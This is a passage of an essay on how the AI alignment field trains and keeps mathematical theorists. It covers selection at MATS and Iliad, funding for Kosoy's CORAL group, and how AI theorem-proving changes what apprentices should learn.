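Iliad selects on similar grounds with a lower threshold, at least at first. In April 2026 a prospective student asked whether university courses in calculus and probability, plus some self-taught linear algebra and analysis, would be enough. Iliad answered that they probably would have been for the April course. By September there were ten times as many applicants, so the answer may well have changed. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad told applicants for the autumn programmes that it would select them on "estimated mathematical strength". If the students of late 2026 keep working in the field longer than those of April, tougher selection will be one obvious reason.

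About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 received offers. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, or only 7% of the total. A typical MATS fellow differs so much from a typical student of Kosoy's that comparing their later careers would reveal very little about the two ways of teaching.

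A fairer test would follow applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so any later difference would mostly come from the programme. MATS could do this, because each stream ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list. Kosoy has only two to four places a year, so she would need about a decade to collect 30 trainees for such a test.

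Selection cannot fully explain who stayed in theory. Larsen also liked mathematics enough to teach himself infra-Bayesianism, but he left. Mathematical ability makes a career in theory possible, but people also need a reason to stay and somewhere to work.

### Colleagues and employers

A theorist with an employer has an income, a supervisor and other people who understand the problem. The employer also decides what counts as progress, which matters because outsiders can't easily judge work in this field. Szucs worked at an organisation where Kosoy directs the research, Gelb continued her series at CORAL, and Matolcsi worked with other theorists at ARC. All three had colleagues who used the same framework.

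Such colleagues might cause people to persist, or organisations might hire people who would have persisted anyway. Probably both happen, but the first effect has limits. A job can keep a doubtful researcher working for a while, though it may not keep an independent-minded one. Matolcsi, for example, left ARC after he lost confidence in its agenda.

In the MATS survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. About 63% had met someone to do research with. One respondent had been talking with the same mentor about research for almost two years. Another had learned that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted that they would be as committed to a career in AI safety without the connections they had made.

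These replies also bear on Shimi's fear that newcomers adopt a mentor's assumptions. One alumnus said that the best part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which Shimi would see as a danger. But the alumnus also came to understand the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in this way, and used that understanding in alignment research. The borrowed ideas may have helped keep the alumnus in research, even if they narrowed what the alumnus looked for.

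Kosoy's trainees have few places to go if they want to keep working on her agenda. According to her funding proposal, CORAL's team was just Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy also has a post at ALTER and is doing a doctorate at the Technion in Israel, and she notes in her profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, that her research is the same in all three. A newcomer would have to be lucky to find a similar way to support one line of work through several positions.

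Openings for theorists elsewhere seemed to be growing in 2026. PIBBSS advertised posts in Toronto for mathematicians at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, with mentors from two local institutes and its own network. The work uses mathematics from physics and geometry to explain what happens inside neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning leader expected the organisation to grow quickly over the following months. An infra-Bayesian trainee could apply to both, but would have to learn another framework first, as Matolcsi did.

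### Money and the programme Kosoy cancelled

Kosoy's 2025 programme failed because she could not pay stipends. Interest in it was also only modest, and with more money she might still have struggled to fill even four places with people who met her standard.

Kosoy hoped to offer jobs to the best participants, but those jobs did not yet exist. A mathematician with a secure postdoctoral post would have been giving up a summer for an uncertain chance of a job in an agenda with two full-time researchers. That would be a sensible reason to hesitate, though nobody has shown that it explains the low interest.

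When Kosoy cancelled the programme, she told people who wanted her as a mentor to consider applying to PIBBSS. She mentored there in 2026, and said that exceptional fellows might afterwards get a paid research fellowship at CORAL if funding allowed. The most specialised apprenticeship therefore continued within a programme that does not commit its fellows to any agenda. Future figures for PIBBSS will also mix people who brought an idea from another discipline with people who worked through Kosoy's list of projects.

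Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL for about a year raised nothing. The group had spent about $400,000 in the year before the request. That money came from the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their share directly to Kosoy. A research group that relies on five funders to support two people can't easily promise a trainee several years of employment.

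The same few funders support people throughout this small field. The Long-Term Future Fund, where Larsen is now a guest manager, also paid for Refine and for part of Wentworth's work with David Lorell. If two or three funders changed their minds about theory, graduates of every kind of programme would suffer, however well trained.

Money seems to be less of a problem during a programme than after it. In summer 2023, MATS paid scholars $4,800 a month, yet 30% of the alumni in its survey said they would have taken part for nothing. People can manage without pay for a few months more easily than for years. One alumnus who had lived on short grants now found them too stressful and was starting to doubt their own ability to do much good in the field. Wentworth and Lorell have had continuing grants and each other to work with, which may explain why their collaboration lasted long enough for its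 central definition to change.

### Training people for the jobs that exist

In 2024 MATS published a study of what kinds of researchers safety teams wanted to hire, and it treated meeting those teams' needs as a goal of its programme. This helps scholars who would otherwise finish their training with no one to employ them.

A critic objected that it was the wrong goal unless the field was already heading in a good direction. Suppose 10,000 researchers worked on interpretability and ten on agent foundations. Most jobs, money and ideas for further projects would then be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising subject. None of this would show that one more theorist was less valuable than one more interpretability researcher. Work with quick, visible results attracts money, which attracts more people, who produce more visible results.

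The critic didn't want MATS to become another Refine, but saw no good argument against moving, say, a fifth of the program in that direction. The critic thought MATS had enough standing to influence funders, and could argue for the work it thought most important instead of only serving the current market. The critic admitted this was hard, because MATS also needed those funders. Working out which jobs should exist would take someone with a deep understanding of the field, wide respect and plenty of time, and the critic could think of nobody with all three. MATS replied that it was reviewing its priorities for the following winter, and one of its leaders published some requests for proposals.

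Demand can also change faster than a programme can train people. In 2026 the head of ARC argued that the safety community undervalues ambitious theory, and was recruiting for it when theory was only one of several tracks at MATS. A programme that had closely followed demand in 2024 would have trained few people for those jobs.

But the critic's proposal puts most of the financial risk on trainees. If a programme prepares someone for an agenda that no one will fund, the trainee has to find the money, and Kosoy's experience suggests that even a well-known researcher can fail to do so. AFFINE's organisers had the same problem funding the longer fellowship they planned after their seminar. Anyone who wants more new research directions has to fund the years after the training as well as the training itself.

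### What a junior theorist should learn when AI proves theorems

AI systems can now do much of the technical work that apprentices used to practise on. In 2026, AFFINE's organisers concluded from this that people should learn to find the right questions. Iliad still looks first for mathematical strength, as its admission rule shows. Mathematicians who train students face the same choice, and several wrote about it that year.

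In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026), who both study the theory of machine learning, the field closest to Kosoy's, describe tools that turn a high-level sketch of a proof into a rigorous one. The version of their essay on the University of Washington's site points out that mathematicians have historically earned their expertise by struggling with problems as junior researchers. This creates a difficulty for any mentor, because if people learn to tell a promising sketch from a hopeless one by writing out proofs, a student who always leaves the proofs to a machine may never learn to write good sketches.

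Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, concludes more generally that mathematicians will have to separate three aims that used to go together: developing new theories, learning to think like a mathematician, and training the next generation. This is because autonomous AI systems can now do many of these things, often faster and better. An exercise may still be worth doing for what the student learns, even if a machine could have produced the result in minutes.

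This weakens one advantage of Kosoy's kind of apprenticeship. Her trainees use the same project to learn the theory and add to it, but if an AI system can write the explanation and prove the results, the project is mainly an exercise. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* suggests what would be left for a person to do. A machine could check each candidate structure much faster than a scholar can, but once all of them have failed, someone still has to decide which requirement to give up. A theorem prover can't settle that, because it depends on what the logic is for.

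The same AI systems could also ease Kosoy's shortage of people. If AI can take on many of her open problems, she may need fewer apprentices to write proofs and more people who can tell whether a definition fits the danger it is meant to describe. Matolcsi did that kind of work when he asked whether an agent that can't count suffering as bad is a sensible model of anything people would want to build. Kosoy's 2026 requirements still put experience proving theorems first.

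Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, is less hopeful about people and machines working side by side. Humans working with chess programs briefly beat the best humans and the best programs playing alone, but a person who overrules the program now plays worse. The blog advises students who love mathematics to do it anyway, to use AI to go further without relying on it, and to remember that the aim is to understand the principles behind the theorems. That advice suits someone who studies mathematics for its own sake, but alignment theorists want their understanding to make AI safer. They also have to ask whether a student will understand enough in time to affect how companies build AI systems.
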